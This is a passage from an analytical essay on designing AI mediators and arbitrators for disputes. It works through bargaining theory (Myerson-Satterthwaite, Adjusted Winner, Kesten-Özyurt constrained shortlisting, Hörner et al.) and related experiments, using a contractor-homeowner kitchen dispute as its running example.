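as the least that an honest, efficient and voluntary rule can let him gain on average. For a fallback of 45, that is 15 units. Averaged over all fallbacks it is 16.7 units, and the homeowner needs as much again. The two sides must therefore receive 33.3 units on average out of settlements that create only 16.7.

### Giving up a premise

An outside subsidy would have to cover the missing 16.7 units per case, a sixth of the amount in dispute. A court system might consider paying that to reduce its caseload. But the rule is easy to abuse because each party's payment goes up when the other reports a lower fallback. Two friends could invent a dispute over 100 units, both report fallbacks of zero, and collect 100 each.

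An arbitrator can do without the subsidy because the parties can't leave. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed rules that encourage honest reports, lead to efficient outcomes and need no outside money, but as Myerson and Satterthwaite point out, some people may expect to lose by taking part. Suppose an arbitrator uses the rule that pays each side the whole gain, and charges each side 8.3 units whether or not they settle. On average, the fees cover the subsidy. A contractor with a fallback of 45 still expects to gain about 7 units. One with a fallback above 59 expects to lose, and would refuse a mediator that charged the same fee.

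An imposed 50–50 split suits the kitchen dispute but would be a poor substitute here, because it also binds pairs whose fallbacks total more than 100. On average, those pairs' losses cancel out the other pairs' gains.

If both sides are certain that a settlement will benefit them, the problem disappears. Suppose everyone knows that the contractor's fallback is never above 55 and the homeowner's is never above 45. The posted split of 55 and 45 then settles every case. In litigation, the saved legal costs create this kind of overlap, and the parties' optimism reduces it. If the kitchen dispute cost each side 5 units in court instead of 15, their fallbacks would be 55 and 45, and they would have nothing to gain from settling. Cheaper adjudication, a selling point of AI arbitration, could therefore make settlements harder to reach.

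Gaps in the range of possible fallbacks can also make efficiency possible. If the contractor's fallback is either 20 or 80 and the homeowner's is either 40 or 100, they can gain from settling only when the fallbacks are 20 and 40, and both would then accept a posted split of 40 for the contractor and 60 for the homeowner. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example and show that even a small chance of the values in between makes efficiency impossible again.

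The least realistic premise for a lawsuit is that the two fallbacks are independent, because both depend on the same evidence. A document that helps the contractor raises his fallback and lowers hers. Ausubel and colleagues note that full efficiency may be possible when the parties' information is correlated, because a rule can then check each side's report against the other's. This probably helps an arbitrator more than a mediator. In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel (2009) studied parties who divide a known sum, have private fallbacks and can veto the final outcome. They found that without a subsidy, some inefficiency is inevitable whenever both sides have private information, whatever the correlation.

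The parties' initial ownership shares also affect their incentive to misreport. When two business partners split up, each may end up buying the other's share or selling their own. A partner who overstates what the firm is worth gets a better price as a seller but pays too much as a buyer, so the incentives to overstate and understate partly offset each other. Ausubel and colleagues summarise a result showing that two partners whose valuations are uniform and independent can separate efficiently if neither owns more than 78.9% of the firm. A divorcing couple who jointly own a house may be in a similar position. The contractor is not, because he always wants more of the escrow money. But he and the homeowner have other things to trade, and *Strategy-proof Multi-Issue Mediation* (Kesten and Özyurt, 2024) shows that negotiating over a second issue can get around the theorem.

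### Splitting the slack when both sides exaggerate

Suppose the parties have only the money to divide, and the mediator has no subsidy and cannot compel them. It splits the difference, as in the first kitchen-dispute example, so each side gets its request plus half of any money left over. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) works out how far selfish parties would exaggerate under the buyer-and-seller version of this rule.

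Suppose both fallbacks are again uniform from 0 to 100, and a homeowner with fallback v requests a + bv. Her requests are then spread evenly between a and a + 100b. The contractor, whose own fallback is v, is considering raising his request r by one unit.

- The extra unit earns him half a unit in every case that still settles. These are the cases in which she requests no more than 100 − r, and their probability is (100 − r − a)/100b.
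- With probability 1/100b, the extra unit destroys a deal. In that deal the requests would have totalled exactly 100, so he would have received r and gained r − v.

He stops raising his request when the two effects are equal:

(100 − r − a)/2 = r − v, which gives r = (100 − a)/3 + 2v/3.

If both sides follow the same formula, then a must equal (100 − a)/3, so a is 25. Each party requests

r = 25 + 2v/3.

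Parties with weak fallbacks exaggerate most. A party requests 25 if its fallback is 0, 45 if it is 30, and 75 if it is 75. A party with a fallback above 75 cannot get a deal, because nobody requests less than 25.

Two such requests total 50 plus two-thirds of the combined fallbacks, so the parties settle only if their fallbacks total 75 or less. If the fallbacks are 30 and 50, the parties would gain 20 units by settling, but their requests are 45 and 58.3, which total 103.3, and the deal fails. The parties in the kitchen dispute would miss a settlement by the same margin, since their fallbacks also total 80.

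Overall, 28% of pairs settle, although 50% could gain from settling. The others in that 50% have the least to gain, so the settlements still realise 14.1 of the possible 16.7 units, or 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in this uniform case, no equilibrium of any voluntary and unsubsidised bargaining process does better.

The version of the rule that relies on truthful reports shows how giving up the missing 16% removes the incentive to lie. The mediator asks for true fallbacks c and h, declares a settlement only if they total 75 or less, and gives the contractor 50 + (c − h)/3. A contractor with a fallback of 45 settles in 30% of cases. If he overstates his fallback by one unit, he gets a third of a unit more in those cases, worth 0.1 on average. But in 1% of cases the lie prevents a settlement that would have gained him 10 units, an average loss of 0.1. So he has nothing to gain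 by lying. If the mediator also approved settlements that created only a few units of gain, a lie would prevent only deals worth little to him, and he would exaggerate.

A designer who wants a strategy-proof rule has to accept a smaller share of the possible gain. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) uses the known result that any such rule, if it is voluntary and pays out exactly what it takes in, is a posted split or a lottery over posted splits. With uniform fallbacks, the best posted split is 50–50. It realises 75% of the possible gain, so the stronger guarantee gives up nine percentage points. In return, the parties no longer need to know how likely each fallback is or trust each other to be rational. I expect many designers would find this worthwhile for an AI mediator, which will deal with people unfamiliar with the idea of an equilibrium.

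A platform that maximizes its profit from the gap between the two sides does far more damage. In the buyer-and-seller model, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that such a platform blocks every deal worth less than half the range of possible values. In a dispute over 100 units, it would allow a settlement only when the two sides' fallbacks total 50 or less.

| Rule, with uniform fallbacks | Pairs that settle | Possible gain realised | Cost or condition |
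|---|---|---|---|
| Settle every worthwhile case | 50% | 100% | A subsidy averaging 16.7 units, or compulsion |
| Split the slack, both sides exaggerating | 28% | 84% | The mediator refuses gains below 25 units |
| Posted 50–50 split | 25% | 75% | Only one division is available |
| Profit-maximising platform | 12.5% | 50% | The platform keeps half of the gain realised |

These percentages depend on the uniform distribution. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism always captures at least half of the possible gain, and that no higher guarantee holds for every distribution. Earlier bounds had placed this guarantee between 0.317 and 0.736. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest language models missed some of the possible gains when bargaining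 on their own, though poor bargaining may explain part of the shortfall.

### Can an AI subtract the exaggeration?

When the requests total 103.3, a mediator with the formula can calculate that the fallbacks total 80 and that refusing the deal would forgo 20 units of gain. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in 7 out of 32 cases, or 22%, the rule forbids a worthwhile deal that can be inferred from the offers. One apparent remedy is a program that learns from past cases how much people exaggerate and corrects for it.

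In the uniform case, the program would estimate each fallback as 1.5 × (r − 25). It would convert requests of 45 and 58.3 back into fallbacks of 30 and 50, then recommend 40 for one side and 60 for the other, so each would gain 10 units. If nobody changed their behaviour, the program would find every worthwhile settlement.

Parties who know about the correction will change their behaviour. The program now splits the difference between its two estimates, so a request matters only through the estimate it produces, and each party can choose a request that produces the estimate it wants. The parties are playing the original game again, with estimates in place of requests. The party with a fallback of 30 wants an estimate of 45, so it requests 55. The party with a fallback of 50 wants an estimate of 58.3 and requests 63.9. The program corrects the requests to 45 and 58.3, which total 103.3, so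 it declares no deal. Retraining the program on the new requests would only start another round of inflation.

The revelation principle shows that a better predictor cannot fix this. Suppose a program always recovered the true fallbacks and split the gain evenly, and the parties, knowing this, had no reason to change their requests. Then honest reporting would also be an equilibrium under a rule that split the difference between reported fallbacks. The kitchen dispute showed that it is not, so no program can correct requests perfectly once the parties have adapted to it. The program and its payout rule together form a mechanism, so the 84% limit applies to them too.

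A milder design corrects requests only after they prove incompatible. This still weakens the fear of losing the deal, which is the main restraint on exaggeration. Suppose a party with a fallback of 30 faces opponents who still request 25 + 2v/3, where v is their fallback, and the program uses that formula to calculate each party's fallback from its request. If the party keeps requesting 45, as the formula prescribes, it gains 11.7 units on average. If it requests about 62, its best choice, it gains 14.8. For every fallback up to 50, the best request is about 17 units above the one the formula prescribes.

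Prediction is more useful when it relies on information that the parties can't manipulate. Suppose a program could determine from court records of similar cases that the contractor's fallback was within 10 units of 45 and the homeowner's within 10 units of 35. Their fallbacks could then be no higher than 55 and 45, so the mediator could post that split without asking either of them for a number. The program would have to be accurate and ignore the parties' own accounts, which they would otherwise start slanting.

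### A test of algorithmic correction

Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered an experiment that he and three colleagues ran online in June 2026, with almost exactly the standard case. Two people divide 100 points, each with a private fallback drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. They play four rounds against changing opponents, and a point is worth a few pence. The plan called for 800 participants in each of four procedures:

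- **Direct bargaining.** The two sides make, revise and accept offers with no help from the platform. After the first minute, the bargaining can break down at random.
- **One-shot requests.** Each side submits a request, and the platform splits any slack. Its recommendation takes effect only if both accept.
- **Requests with revision.** This works the same way, but if the requests are incompatible each side may change its request once.
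- **Algorithmic correction.** If the requests are incompatible, the platform estimates each side's fallback from its request. If the estimates total 100 or less, it splits the slack between them and recommends the result, which either side can reject.

If everyone played equilibrium strategies, none of these procedures could realise more than 84% of the possible gain. Real participants could do better, because many people dislike lying, and a pair who requested their true fallbacks would never miss a worthwhile deal. The registration says standard bargaining theory doesn't give a good reason for second chances or algorithmic help, although real platforms use both.

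The program learned its correction from the one-shot group by regressing fallbacks on requests. The regression estimates the average fallback among people who made a given request, so some of them will have a fallback above the estimate. A recommendation based on the average may give such a person less than they would get by refusing. They can protect themselves by vetoing it, but then there is no deal.

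The researchers had planned to retrain the program on requests made under the correction, in case people behaved differently under it. In an update on 8 July, they reported that requests in the one-shot and corrected groups did not differ significantly, so retraining would have changed little. They planned instead to test a stronger correction, which subtracts 1.5 times the estimated exaggeration, with another 600 participants.

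Suppose two people request 60 and 70, and the program estimates their fallbacks at 48 and 56. These total 104, so the ordinary correction recommends no deal. The stronger one lowers the requests to 42 and 49, which total 91, and recommends 46.5 and 53.5. If the true fallbacks were 48 and 56, both people would reject that deal because their fallbacks would be better. The stronger correction helps only when the ordinary one has left the estimates too high. The researchers chose it because simulations on the original data suggested it might improve outcomes.

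The registration lists no results paper, so it is not yet public whether either correction produced more settlements or higher earnings. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations, which would be only a few points, so an increase in requests of anywhere near 17 points should have shown up. These participants evidently didn't exploit the correction as a fully informed and selfish party would.

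They had little chance to learn how, because the instructions mentioned that the system might make an AI-based recommendation in limited circumstances but didn't explain how it would calculate one. Those who faced the stronger correction saw the same instructions. With four rounds and a few pence per point, most people had no reason to work it out. The result suggests that a correction can keep working for a while when people don't understand it, which is a much weaker property than incentive compatibility.

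Participants in an older experiment, reported in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?* (Gabuthy and Marchand, 2004), had more time to adapt. They bargained for 40 rounds under an automated rule that settled a case once the two offers were within a set range. That tolerance works like a crude correction because it forgives some exaggeration. Participants took aggressive positions and the rule failed to promote agreements, although the problem was smaller when the threat of disagreement was more credible. Insurers and law firms that use one platform for hundreds of disputes would have even more practice and much more money at stake.

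## Trading one issue against another

If the contractor in the kitchen dispute does the repair early and the homeowner withdraws her angry review, each gives way on something minor and gets something important. Negotiators call this logrolling. It can make a settlement worthwhile for both parties even when no split of the escrow money alone would. But the mediator has to learn which issue matters more to each party, and a party can gain by misstating its priorities.

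### Dividing issues by points

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed Adjusted Winner, a procedure that turns the parties' stated priorities into a settlement. Each party spreads 100 points over the issues, and each issue goes to whoever put more points on it. The party with the higher total then gives the other party part of what it won until their totals are equal, starting with the issue where the ratio of its points to the other party's is smallest. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) reports that people have used the procedure in divorces and that New York University patented it.

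Suppose these are the true priorities in the kitchen dispute:

| Issue | Contractor | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 units in escrow | 50 | 40 |
| When the repair happens | 10 | 50 |
| Whether the review stays up | 40 | 10 |

If both report honestly, the contractor first wins the money and the review, which are together worth 90 points to him, and the homeowner wins the timing, worth 50 to her. His points exceed hers by less on the money than on the review, so he gives her 44 of the 100 units of money. Each party then has 67.8 points.

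Suppose the contractor has guessed the homeowner's priorities. He reports 41 for the money, 48 for the timing and 11 for the review, almost the same as her list. He still wins the money and the review, but they appear to be worth only 52 points to him, against her 50, so he hands back about 2 units of money instead of 44. He ends up with 88.8 points by his true priorities, and she gets 51 by hers.

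An honest party always gets at least half of the total value by its own count, whatever the other side reports, so the homeowner's 51 points are close to her worst possible result. Aziz and colleagues show that when one party reports honestly and the other submits a near-copy of that report, the outcome is always close to an equilibrium, since either party could gain only slightly by changing its report. They also show that, with a suitable tie-breaking rule, exact equilibria exist and keep at least three-quarters of the best possible total. The contractor's lie mostly moves value from the homeowner to him.

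The damage is much greater if both parties misreport. Suppose the homeowner reports 50 for the money, 11 for the timing and 39 for the review. This is nearly the contractor's true list, and he reports nearly hers. The procedure then gives him the timing and 45 units of money, and gives her the review and 55 units. Each wins the issue that matters least to them, and they get about 32 points each by their true priorities.

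This kind of lie depends on knowing what the other side wants. A mediator who privately tells the contractor how badly the homeowner needs an early repair gives him most of what he needs to exploit her.

A cleverer way of dividing the issues probably wouldn't solve the problem. In *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, Root and Ahn (2020) found that, for a broad class of allocation problems, every strategy-proof and efficient rule for two people is an "adapted local dictatorship". Roughly, when the two want incompatible things, the rule fixes in advance which of them must give way. Adjusted Winner treats the parties evenly, which leaves it open to manipulation.

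### Asking for limits instead of priorities

Kesten and Özyurt (*Management Science*, 2025) get a better result by asking the parties for less information. Their model has a main issue and a second issue. The parties rank the possible outcomes on each issue in opposite orders, and everyone knows these rankings. Each party keeps private which outcomes it would refuse on the main issue. Everyone knows that both parties prefer any outcome on the second issue to no agreement.

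Suppose the escrow agent can pay the contractor 65, 55 or 45 units, and the contractor can do the repair in one, two or three weeks. The contractor is busy, so he prefers a later date, while the client prefers an earlier one. Both would rather have the repair on any of these dates than not at all, since it also protects the contractor from a later claim over the defects.

When the parties negotiate only over money, no rule can be strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational. Suppose both parties would accept any of the three payments. If the rule picks 45 or 55, the contractor can gain by claiming that he would refuse anything below 65. That leaves 65 as the only payment acceptable to both, so an efficient rule has to recommend it. If the rule picks 65, the homeowner can gain by claiming that she would accept only 45.

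The second issue lets the mediator offset what the contractor gains from that lie. The mediator offers only three packages: 65 units with a repair in one week, 55 with a repair in two weeks, and 45 with a repair in three. Suppose each week matters as much to both parties as 12 units of money. If extra time is counted from the one-week date, the packages are worth 65, 67 and 69 to the contractor. If the mediator would have recommended the middle package, claiming to need 65 units gets him 10 more units of money but loses him a week worth 12.

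Kesten and Özyurt call the condition behind this quid pro quo. Write y(x) for the date that goes with payment x, and suppose the mediator's rule ranks x ahead of another payment, x′. The party who would prefer x′ if the date were the same must still like the higher-ranked package at least as much:

u(x, y(x)) ≥ u(x′, y(x′)).

No other date combined with x′ can make a package that both parties prefer, either. The condition must hold for every pair of payments the rule might need to choose between. Kesten and Özyurt prove that it is necessary and sufficient, assuming that a party always prefers a better outcome on one issue if the other stays the same, and that no outcome on the second issue can make up for a breached limit on the main one.

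The second issue doesn't have to be very important overall. In an example from an earlier draft, *Efficient and Incentive Compatible Mediation* (Kesten and Özyurt, 2018), the outcomes on the main issue are worth 100, 98 and 90 points and those on the second are worth 20, 12 and 10. Even the worst outcome on the main issue is worth 4.5 times the best on the second. But the gap between best and worst is 10 points on both issues, which is enough for gains on the second to offset losses on the main one, and the three packages are each worth 110 points.

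### The family of honest rules

Under every rule that satisfies the three requirements, the mediator ranks the packages before hearing from either party. Each party then reports its limit, and the mediator recommends the highest-ranked package that respects both limits. If no package respects both, there is no deal.

The proof depends on consistency. Suppose a rule recommended 55 units in one case and 65 in another, although both parties would have accepted either payment in both cases. A party who preferred the other payment could get it by reporting a different limit. A strategy-proof rule must therefore always make the same choice between the same two payments, which amounts to following a fixed order.

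The mediator can choose an order that favours one side. If it ranks the packages from 65 units down to 45, the homeowner always gets her favourite among those that respect both limits, because she values the early repair more than the extra money. This order is useful if the contractor cares little about the date, for example if a week is worth only 4 units to him. If the middle package came first, he would have a reason to claim that he needs 65 units, because 65 with the earliest date is worth more to him than 55 plus a week worth 4. With 65 first, he cannot get a higher payment by overstating what he needs. The homeowner has no reason to rule out a payment either, because doing so would delay the repair.

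The most even-handed member of the family, which Kesten and Özyurt call constrained shortlisting, ranks the middle package first and the others by how close they are to it. A mediator can run it as a short conversation, starting by asking the contractor for the lowest payment he would accept. If he says 45, the mediator lets the homeowner choose among 45 units with a repair in three weeks, 55 with a repair in two, and no deal on the money. She takes the middle package if she can pay 55, and the smaller payment if she can't. An AI mediator could explain this to both parties in a few sentences, which isn't possible with most mechanisms.

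The second issue needs at least as many possible outcomes as the main one because every payment needs its own date. If payments of 65 and 55 units both came with a repair in two weeks, the contractor could claim to need 65 and lose nothing on the date. This requirement is also why Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which rules out efficient bargaining over a price alone, still holds. A sale has a price and a probability of going ahead, but an efficient rule almost always sets that probability at either 0 or 1, which gives too few values to match with a whole range of prices.

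### Two valuations and a known surplus

Kesten and Özyurt give a numerical example in their online appendix. A seller owns a good worth either 0.2 or 0.6 to her and either 0.2 or 0.6 to the buyer. Each knows only their own valuation. Both know that if they trade, they also share a surplus of 0.4. The mediator asks for the valuations and recommends a price and a division of the surplus.

| Seller reports | Buyer reports | Recommendation | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
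|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Price 0.4, surplus split 0.2 each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Price 0.2, all the surplus to the seller | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Price 0.6, all the surplus to the buyer | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | No trade | 0 | 0 |

The gains in the table assume honest reports. These are the possible lies:

- A seller with a valuation of 0.2 claims 0.6. If the buyer reports 0.6, the price rises to 0.6 but she loses her share of the surplus, so she still gains 0.4. If the buyer reports 0.2, she loses the trade and gains nothing instead of 0.4.
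- A seller with a valuation of 0.6 claims 0.2. She receives either 0.4 plus 0.2 of the surplus, or 0.2 plus 0.4. Both add up to 0.6, which is what the good is worth to her, so she gains nothing, as before.
- A buyer with a valuation of 0.6 claims 0.2. If the seller reports 0.2, the price falls to 0.2 but he loses his share of the surplus, so his gain stays at 0.4. If the seller reports 0.6, he loses a trade that would have gained him 0.4.
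- A buyer with a valuation of 0.2 claims 0.6. He pays 0.4 and gets back 0.2, or pays 0.6 and gets back 0.4. Either way he pays 0.2 on balance for something worth 0.2 to him.

No party gains by lying, though several lies make no difference. The mechanism is also efficient, because the only pair that doesn't trade would lose 0.4 by moving the good to someone who values it less, and that loss exactly cancels the surplus.

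The example is less impressive than it looks, however, because the mediator could have offered the same terms as a posted split. In every trade, the seller receives 0.6 in total and the buyer pays a net 0.2. A posted split works here because the surplus is just large enough to satisfy both the most demanding seller and the least generous buyer.

No rule would work with a smaller surplus. To keep sellers honest, a rule must give both kinds of seller the same total, which must be at least 0.6, when they trade with a buyer who values the good at 0.6. Otherwise, one kind would imitate the other. Likewise, both kinds of buyer must pay the same net amount to a seller who values the good at 0.2, and that amount can't exceed 0.2. When a 0.2 seller meets a 0.6 buyer, the seller must therefore receive at least 0.6 while the buyer pays at most 0.2, so the surplus has to cover a gap of at least 0.4.

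The kitchen packages achieve more than a posted split could, because the precedence rule allows an offer of 65 units with a repair in one week to a contractor who could not accept 55.

### Where the guarantee fails

The kitchen packages rely on the contractor's limit being absolute. If his fallback on the money is 60 units, the model assumes he would refuse 55 whatever the date. That makes sense if he owes his suppliers 60 units this month. It also makes sense for an insurance company's negotiator who has no authority to pay above a certain figure. But a contractor who adds up the benefits would accept 55 units and an extra week worth 12 units to him. Under constrained shortlisting, he would understate his limit to get that package. This misreport is fairly harmless, since it makes a settlement more likely. Many real limits on money are probably flexible in this way.

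The value of the second issue can be partly private. Constrained shortlisting works if a week is worth at least 10 units to the contractor, so the mediator doesn't need to know whether it is worth 12 or 30. But if some contractors value a week at 4 units and the mediator can't identify them, the guarantee fails for them unless the mediator switches to an order that doesn't depend on their willingness to trade.

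Trading one issue against another fails completely if each side also has a private limit on the second issue, as Kesten and Özyurt prove in the 2018 draft. Suppose both parties would accept any outcome. They want opposite things, so at least one of them doesn't get its favourite outcome on some issue. That party can claim that it would refuse everything except its favourite on both issues. An efficient and individually rational rule must then give it both favourites, so it gains by lying. The homeowner could do this if the mediator didn't know whether she could tolerate a repair in three weeks.

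Asking more questions doesn't help either. Kesten and Özyurt note that a similar impossibility would return if the mediator asked each party to rank all nine combinations of payment and date. An AI mediator that invites people to describe everything they care about gives them more ways to steer the result than one that asks for a single limit.

Extra issues are easier to handle than extra parties. With more than two issues, the mediator can put those with private limits in one group and those without in another, then treat each group as a single issue. With more than two parties, the result holds if they fall into two camps, each with shared interests. A tile supplier that sided with the contractor on everything would belong to the contractor's camp. For a supplier with interests of its own, Kesten and Özyurt offer no solution and call for further research.

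### Experiments on one and two issues

In *Experimental investigation of ODR systems*, Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt (2023) registered a laboratory test of whether a second issue helps in practice. (ODR is online dispute resolution.) Pairs of participants divided 100 items of type A, with private fallbacks drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. In the two-issue version, they also divided 100 items of type B, which both lost if they failed to agree. Each B item was worth between 0.7 and 1.3 times as much as an A item, and each participant knew only their own multiplier. The plan called for 720 participants, each playing 20 rounds against changing opponents. Some pairs bargained freely, and others submitted a request to a program.

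Half of the rounds had a "strong fallback". In these rounds, a participant who agreed to fewer A items than their fallback scored zero, regardless of how many B items they got. In the other rounds the fallback was weak, and B items could make up for a shortage of A items.

With a private multiplier, honest reporting can still be the better choice on average even when strategy-proofness fails. Under constrained shortlisting, a participant gives up one B item for each A item above 50, so someone with a multiplier of 1 or more never gains by exaggerating. For a participant with a fallback of 40 and a multiplier of 0.7, an equal split of both types is worth 85 points, while 60 A items and 40 B items are worth 88. They would claim 60 if they knew that the opponent would ask for very little. But they don't know this, and claiming 60 loses every deal with an opponent who asks for more than 40. Against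 honest opponents, the exaggeration gains about 1 point on average and loses about 9.

The weak fallback gives participants the opposite incentive. A participant with a fallback of 80 and a multiplier of 1 who asks for 80 can settle with only a fifth of opponents, those who ask for 20 or less. Asking for 50 instead leads to an equal split, also worth 100 points, with half of all opponents. The strong fallback is therefore the better test of the theory.

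The researchers planned to look especially at pairs whose fallbacks total between 75 and 100, who get no deal under the best rule for money alone. Many of these pairs should settle if the second issue works as the theory predicts. The experiment finished in July 2023, but the registration lists no paper, results or public data. The change log in the AEA RCT Registry's *Experimental investigation of ODR systems* (2026) shows that the researchers removed a two-step version of the program from the public description in April 2026. They may never have run that version, but it is worth checking if a paper appears.

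A second experiment will measure honesty directly. The AEA RCT Registry's *An experiment on algorithmic mediation* (2026) describes a study by Sukran Dinc, Kesten and Özyurt, due to run until March 2027. The researchers plan for 480 participants, half using the Kesten–Özyurt mechanism and half bargaining freely, for ten rounds each. One main outcome, labelled sincerity, is how far participants' demands exceed their fallbacks. The study also varies whether participants can see their opponent's gender, to test whether an algorithm narrows gender gaps in negotiated outcomes.

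The design has no group that uses an algorithm people can manipulate. If people are more sincere with the program than in free bargaining, the reason could be the incentive to be honest, or that they state one number to a program instead of haggling with a person. Adding a group whose program splits the difference on a single issue would separate these explanations.

### A language model that sees the priorities

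Language models seem to be good at proposing trades once they know what each side wants. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The issues were a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues, and GPT-4o always played the buyer, whose points were fixed. Each pair had a GPT-5 mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see the points.

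The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed most, disputants with the AI mediator seemed to score more points in total, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The AI didn't clearly produce more settlements. Disputes ended in a walkaway 47% of the time with the AI, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

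The experiment can't show how the AI would handle strategic parties, because Hale and Gratch paid sellers according to the points they had entered, so whatever priorities a seller reported became their true priorities for the bonus. The buyer put only 14 points on keeping its own review up, so a seller who guessed this could even have put all 100 points on getting that review removed and earned the full bonus from an easy concession. That kind of misreport is unusual, because in a real dispute a party more often gains by pretending to care about something it is willing to trade away.

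Scores based on stated priorities can also hide the damage that lies do. When both parties in the kitchen dispute copied each other's lists, Adjusted Winner credited each with 66.5 points, almost the same as the 67.8 they would have had from honest reports. By their true priorities, the settlement was worth about 32 to each. A better test would assign participants their true values, pay them according to those values, and let them tell the mediator whatever they liked.

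## Confidential reports to a mediator who cannot impose an outcome

Suppose the contractor and the homeowner have only the escrow money to divide, and the mediator has no subsidy, no information of its own and no power over either of them. It still decides what each side learns about the other and whether the talks continue. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how a mediator can use these two decisions to give both sides a reason to report honestly. The paper is about states on the brink of war, but private information can also keep lawsuits from settling.

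In their model, two parties contest a fixed sum, and each knows only whether it is strong or weak. Conflict destroys part of the sum, but a strong party that fights a weak one still ends up with more than half of the original amount. In a lawsuit, a strong party might have a dated message that would persuade a judge. Each party's fallback depends on the other's strength, so a contractor with good evidence can't tell how he would do in court until he knows what evidence the homeowner has. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed instead that each party knows its own fallback.

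In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested the model with numbers that fit the kitchen dispute. The parties contest 100 units, and going to court uses up 30. In court, each party gets 35 if both are strong or both are weak. If only one is strong, that party gets 70 and the other gets nothing. Each party is independently strong with probability one half.

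A strong party therefore expects 52.5 from court, the average of 70 and 35, and will refuse an equal split unless it learns something about its opponent. The best a mediator with no information can do is offer one party 70 and the other 30. This settles the dispute whenever the second party is weak, which is half the time.

### Why talks must sometimes fail

The obvious rule gives every weak party a reason to lie, so the mediator learns nothing from their reports. Under this rule, the mediator asks both sides how strong they are, recommends 50–50 if they give the same answer, and recommends 70–30 in favour of the strong party if they don't. If everybody were honest, every dispute would settle. But a weak contractor who admits he is weak gets 50 against a weak homeowner and 30 against a strong one, an average of 40. If he claims to be strong, he gets 70 or 50, an average of 60.

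The mediator can't fine a party or check its evidence, but it can end the talks. This hurts a weak party that claimed to be strong more than it hurts a truly strong one, because against a strong opponent in court, the weak party gets nothing and the strong party gets 35. So the mediator should let the talks fail in some of the cases where both sides claim to be strong.

If the rest of the rule stays the same, the mediator has to withdraw from 80% of the cases in which both parties report being strong. A weak contractor who lies then gets 70 from a weak homeowner, but against a strong one he gets 50 only a fifth of the time. He averages 40, the same as if he had been honest. But 20% of all disputes then end in court, all of them between two strong parties who would both have preferred 50 to the 35 they get.

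### Why the mediator must also blur

The mediator can save some of those settlements by sometimes recommending 50–50 when one side is strong and the other weak. A weak party then loses less by admitting its weakness and gains less by pretending to be strong. A strong party will refuse 50 if it knows that its opponent is weak, so the offer has to look the same as the one that two strong parties receive.

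Let m be the chance of a 50–50 recommendation when the reports differ, and s the chance of one when both claim strength. In the remaining cases, the mediator recommends 70–30 if the reports differ and walks out if both claim strength. A weak party has no reason to lie if

½ × 50 + ½ × [30(1 − m) + 50m] ≥ ½ × [70(1 − m) + 50m] + ½ × 50s.

The left side is a weak party's average payoff from admitting weakness, and the right side is its payoff from claiming strength. The inequality simplifies to s ≤ 0.2 + 0.8m, so more blurring allows more settlements between strong parties.

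A strong party that receives an offer of 50 has to weigh the chance that its opponent is weak, which is proportional to m, against the chance that its opponent is strong, which is proportional to s. It accepts if

50(m + s) ≥ 70m + 35s,

or m ≤ 0.75s. The largest s that satisfies both conditions is 0.5, with m at 0.375. The best rule is therefore:

- If both sides say they are weak, recommend 50–50.
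- If one says strong and the other weak, recommend 70–30 with probability 5/8 and 50–50 with probability 3/8.
- If both say they are strong, recommend 50–50 half of the time and walk out the other half.

Now 87.5% of disputes settle instead of 80%. A weak party gets 43.75 on average whether or not it lies. A strong party that receives an offer of 50 infers a 3/7 chance that its opponent is weak, so going to court is worth exactly 50 to it.

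On average, only weak parties gain from mediation. A weak party would average 17.5 in court, so mediation brings it 26.25 units. A strong party averages 52.5 both with the mediator and in court, so it has no reason to refuse mediation or to ask for it.

### Arbitration and direct talk

Hörner and colleagues compared this mediator with an arbitrator whose decisions are binding only if both parties agree to take part. Such an arbitrator can't simply impose 50–50, because strong parties would stay away. Its best rule awards 62.5 to a strong party against a weak one and sends half of the strong pairs to court. A mediator can't recommend 62.5, because the strong party would infer that its opponent is weak and go to court for 70. But the mediator's lottery between 70 and 50 also averages 62.5. The mediator and the arbitrator therefore settle the same share of disputes, and Hörner and colleagues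 proved that this holds throughout their model.

Direct talk can't always match confidential reports to a mediator, because a mediator can't obscure claims the parties have already heard from each other. In this example, honest direct talk achieves at most 80%, and even that requires a public lottery to decide when the talks fail.

The size of the mediator's advantage depends on two ratios. The first, γ, is what a strong party gains by fighting a weak opponent instead of splitting equally, divided by what it loses by fighting a strong one. Here γ is (70 − 50)/(50 − 35), or 4/3. The second, λ, is the probability that an opponent is strong divided by the probability that it is weak, which is 1 here.

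If λ is at least γ, strong opponents are so common that everyone accepts an equal split and nobody needs a mediator. Mediation beats direct talk when λ lies between γ/2 and γ. If a court case costs 30 units, that range corresponds to between 40% and 57% of parties being strong. If fewer are strong, direct talk does as well as mediation.

Mediation also has an advantage when λ < γ < 1. If a strong party always takes everything left after a fight with a weak one, γ is below 1 when court would use up more than a third of the money. The danger then is that a strong party will pretend to be weak, learn from a 50–50 offer that its opponent is weak, and sue. To prevent this, the mediator sometimes recommends an unequal split to two weak parties.

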